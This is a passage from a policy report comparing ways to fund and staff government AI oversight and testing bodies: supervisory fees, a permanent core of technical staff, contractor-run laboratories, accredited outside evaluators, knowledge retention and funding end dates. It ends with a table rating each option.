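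New York has a simpler rule. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a new state office. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, charges them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. The clause doesn't mention profit, so a loss-making developer would presumably pay too. It also doesn't define the shares, which may lead to disputes like those in the EU. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's similar law nor earlier versions of New York's had such a charge.

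There is no evidence yet on how well this will work. In September, the office had just hired its first full-time employee, a lawyer with a background in compliance (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, it had opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

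The office's main weakness is political. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court or Congress overrode the RAISE Act, the office would lose its duties and its fee income at the same time, because both come from that law.

### Fees that expire and fees that do not

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help cover the cost of reviewing new medicines, but the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. The current ones run until the end of September 2027. Congress has renewed the fees six times, although in 2022 it did so on the last possible day. Staff whose salaries depend on the fees could therefore lose their funding every five years, though each renewal makes the next seem more likely.

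The FDA's fees have lasted partly because drug companies support them. A drug can't go on sale without approval, and a better-staffed agency approves it sooner. AI developers don't have this reason to support a fee where they can release a model without permission. They might support one if a law made them wait for a test result before releasing a model. Developers gain less from a voluntary testing centre, although OpenAI's requests for more funding for the American centre show that some see a benefit.

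British regulators can charge fees without this periodic renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, consults each year on what to charge them, but its power to charge fees doesn't expire. Ofcom, the communications regulator, bases its online safety fees on companies' revenue, so a large company can owe a fee even in a year when it makes a loss. For AI developers with high sales and no profit, revenue would be a much steadier basis for fees than the EU's cap.

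Permanent fees can still raise too little money. Britain's medicines regulator planned large job cuts in 2021 after Brexit ended its paid work for the EU's medicines agency. An independent income doesn't make a body safe from politicians either, as the closure of 18F showed, although it seems to have helped British executive agencies a little.

### Whether fees make a regulator depend on industry

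A regulator funded by the companies it oversees may become reluctant to upset them. The best-known evidence of harm comes from American drug reviews. Before each renewal of the fees that drug companies pay it, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines that companies obtained in return for the fees, and fees charged without such an agreement might not cause it.

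The EU's experience is more reassuring. By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings against companies that pay the fee or their services, and that December it fined the social network X €120 million. Companies have also taken the Commission to court eleven times, which they would have little reason to do if they had captured it. But nobody knows whether the Commission would have been stricter if taxpayers had funded its oversight instead.

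The terms of payment probably matter more than where the money comes from. Companies that pay the EU's fee can't withhold it after an unwelcome finding, choose their examiner or bargain over what the Commission investigates. A company that pays voluntarily can threaten to do all three. By this standard, Britain's institute is already more exposed to pressure from companies than a fee like the EU's would make it, because developers can stop cooperating at any time.

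The small number of leading AI developers is another risk. A regulator that got almost 90% of its income from one company, as in the table, would hesitate to do anything that might drive that company out of the market. The government could reduce this risk by paying a fixed part of the budget itself and letting the regulator build up a reserve. Under a related safeguard in US law, Congress must maintain a minimum level of its own funding so that drug fees don't replace it.

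### A permanent core with rotating specialists

An institute can give permanent jobs to some of its technical staff and fill its other technical posts with people on fixed terms or on loan. This guards against all the contracts expiring at once, and it keeps the advantages of short-term posts, such as staff with recent experience in AI companies.

Suppose 40 people in a team of 100 have permanent jobs and a tenth of them leave each year, while the other 60 serve strict two-year terms. The team has to replace about 34 people a year, but about 29 of the 100 will have been there for at least three years. That number falls to about 15 with a permanent core of 20, and to none if everyone serves two years.

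No study has tested this mix in an AI institute. The case for it rests on arithmetic and on the research on ambulance companies and Brazilian schools, which found that losing experienced staff did measurable harm. The mix would fail if the permanent jobs went mainly to administrators, because the people who stayed couldn't explain the tests. It could also cause resentment if the visitors earned far more than the colleagues who trained them. The permanent staff need competitive pay too, or they will leave for industry.

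### A contractor-run national laboratory

The US government already pays universities and non-profit organisations to run research centres, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a similar centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would study how to measure AI systems, test them for security risks, and advise on standards and export controls.

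The main attraction of a laboratory run by a contractor is that it could pay more. According to the proposal, people who have just finished a doctorate often earn twice the normal federal pay limit at an AI company, and senior researchers five times as much or more. A contractor's employees aren't civil servants, so neither federal pay limits nor the rules on probationary employees apply to them. The laboratory could also let researchers publish, which many can't do in industry.

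The Federation of American Scientists describes two possible sizes for a laboratory. The smaller would employ dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly what the administration has requested for the testing centre in 2027. Its example of the larger is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per person for all costs, including buildings and computers. A laboratory that paid its researchers close to industry salaries would cost much more or employ far fewer people.

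Setting up the laboratory would also take time. The government has to publish several notices, choose a contractor and sign an agreement, which took about 18 months for recent centres. The agreement can last no more than five years before renewal, so the laboratory would have an end date too.

Employing staff through a contractor doesn't protect them from budget cuts either. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 530 people in February 2024 while Congress was still deciding how much to spend on a Mars mission. This option therefore protects best against losing people to better-paid jobs and against civil service dismissals. It protects much less against a shortage of money or a hostile administration, which could decline to renew the agreement.

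The objection about accountability is harder to answer. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges past concerns that agencies renewed such contracts without enough transparency or without properly considering alternatives, and that some centres went beyond their original purpose. The Energy Department supervised its laboratories more closely after problems there, which led to complaints of micromanagement. A contractor may also have other clients, although the rules require the centre to be free of conflicts of interest. For an AI laboratory, that requirement could rule out a university department that gets research money from the companies whose models it would test.

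Federal rules also require the sponsoring department to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and the proposal relies on the existing testing centre for that expertise. The laboratory could therefore supplement the government's own team but not replace it. If the Commerce Department let its testers go because a contractor now did the work, nobody in the department could tell whether the contractor was doing it well.

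### Accredited outside evaluators

A government can also leave the testing to private organisations and only decide which of them are good enough to do it. The skills then survive in several organisations even if a government office closes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should set up a body to oversee private auditors instead.

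The proposed clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect a fee from AI developers that chose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. A firm that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to please them. If the clearinghouse assigns the work instead, a strict auditor doesn't lose it to a lenient one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar pool of industry money under an independent non-profit, with minimum requirements for assessors such as a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses and strong internal security.

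Neutral assignment removes one conflict of interest but leaves another. The fee is optional, so developers could leave the scheme together if its audits became too demanding, and every auditor would lose income. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by an advocate of licensed private testers, proposes more legal clarity for companies that pass. This would give companies a reason to stay, but also a stronger interest in keeping the standard low. A compulsory fee would be safer, but it would need a law that many developers might oppose.

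The cost of accredited outside testing is hard to predict. Someone has to pay for the accreditation staff before any developer signs up, and testing firms compete with governments and AI companies for the same specialists. New York's legislature considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement before passing the RAISE Act, according to MultiState.

Accreditation also provides little information about any one model. Singapore already accredits AI testers, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* warns buyers that an assessment covers only a defined set of risks at the time of the test. It doesn't cover later changes to the system, and the buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, supports outside scrutiny because companies may judge themselves too leniently, but it notes that audits first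 need agreed criteria for the audit and the auditor. The government needs people who have tested models themselves to write these criteria, notice when a new kind of model has made them useless, and judge the firms it accredits.

### Keeping knowledge when people leave

All of these arrangements will lose some specialists, so it also matters how much of their knowledge stays behind. In the model of lost experience that David and Brachet used for ambulance companies, an employer that replaces a worker in a fast-moving field loses 5 units of experience under the invented numbers given earlier. If better records doubled the share of old experience that the employer keeps, from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss would fall to 4. If a handover also raised a newcomer's first-period learning from half to three-quarters of an established worker's, the loss would fall to 3. In this model, records and handovers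 reduce different parts of the loss, so an institute gains from doing both.

Published methods help most when they explain decisions as well as steps, such as why the team rejected an easier version of a hacking test. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes and leaves a copy that a minister can't remove by closing the institute. Some methods have to stay secret because they would help criminals, or because developers could train their models on the test. An institute can keep those in a restricted archive elsewhere in government, so that the records survive if the institute closes.

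Shared software spreads the knowledge further. Other institutes and private testers use Britain's Inspect tool, so many people outside the British institute know how to run and repair it. Shared test data can help similarly. NIST runs a voluntary programme that scores AI models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned the first version has too few datasets to predict how models will perform in general. Someone has to keep adding datasets, so shared tools don't remove the need for staff.

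Overlapping contracts are better for knowledge that nobody has written down. If a head of testing leaves in June and the successor starts in April, the two can run several evaluations together. Paying a successor to overlap for three months with each of the fifteen British specialists whose approvals end in 2027 would cost about £540,000 at £145,000 a year, before pensions and taxes. That is less than 1% of the institute's annual budget. The institute could also spread the end dates over two years, so that it never has to replace seven senior people in two months.

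The date of the renewal decision may matter most, because staff can't hand over their work if there is no money for a successor. The early departures that Schwerdt found in Austria came in the last six months, and hiring someone who needs a security clearance can take about as long. A government that decides a year before the end date gives staff an answer before most of them start looking, and has time to replace those who still leave. Britain's institute has a published plan that ends in March 2030, so the decision would be due by March 2029. Approvals for the first of the fifteen specialists may end in April 2027, so a year's notice would have meant a decision in April 2026.

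### The case for end dates

An end date makes someone ask whether a body is still worth its cost. Without one, critics have to persuade busy ministers to close it, while its staff and clients have good reason to defend it. The record of British executive agencies shows that poor performance doesn't reliably lead to closure.

AI institutes could well outlive their usefulness. Private auditors might do the testing better, or another agency might take over the most important part of it, as the National Security Agency has begun to do for hacking tests in the United States. AI agents may let ten people do the work of a hundred. A team could also keep publishing tests that developers ignore and no official uses. In any of these cases, the money and the scarce specialists would do more good elsewhere.

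An end date can close a body that is no longer worth having, but the uncertainty it creates harms bodies that should continue. Suppose an institute costs £60 million a year and there is a 10% chance that it is no longer worth having. Closing such a body four years sooner would save £240 million, or £24 million on average across all cases. If the harm in the other 90% of cases is worth more than about £27 million each, or roughly five months of the budget, the end date costs more than it saves. The illustrative team of 100 whose renewal came six months late lost about 140 person-years of work before it recovered, which is well over a year's output. The institute would have saved some salaries, but probably not enough to make up for the lost work.

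A government can get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by holding the review well before the funding ends. Reviewers from outside the department could assess the institute in the fourth year of a six-year budget. They could ask whether its tests found problems that developers had missed, whether companies changed their products as a result, and whether other testers use its tools. If the review was favorable, ministers would extend the budget two years before anyone's job was at risk. If it was unfavorable, the institute would have two years to move useful staff and tools to other offices.

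Hard end dates still suit work that a team can finish. They may also be necessary to get started, because a finance ministry that would refuse a permanent body may agree to a three-year trial. The government can then use those three years to plan what comes afterwards. The Vaccine Taskforce's former leaders thought Britain had failed to plan for what would follow the taskforce.

### Which option protects what

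Combining a law that sets a revenue-based fee with a permanent technical core would fill most of the gaps that either leaves on its own. The table rates how well each option protects the five layers of expertise. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since no government has tried all of these options for AI oversight.

| Option | Organisation | People | Working knowledge | Function | Access and authority |
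|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Strong, unless it expires | Weak | Weak | Moderate; still needs money | Strong, if it includes powers |
| Multi-year settlement | Moderate, until the last year or two | Moderate, if contracts are as long as the budget | Weak | Moderate | None |
| Compulsory supervisory fee | Moderate | Weak, if the jobs are temporary | Weak | Strong, while the law stands and companies can pay | Moderate; the same law can add powers |
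| Permanent core with rotating specialists | None | Strong for the core | Strong | Moderate | Moderate; companies deal with people they know |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Moderate, in five-year steps | Strong on pay, weak against budget cuts | Strong, but outside government | Moderate | Weak; depends on the sponsoring department |
| Accredited outside evaluators | None | Moderate; skills stay in private firms | Moderate, spread across firms | Moderate, while companies take part | Weak, if companies can opt out |
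| Published methods, shared tools, overlaps and early renewal | None | Moderate, mostly from early renewal | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
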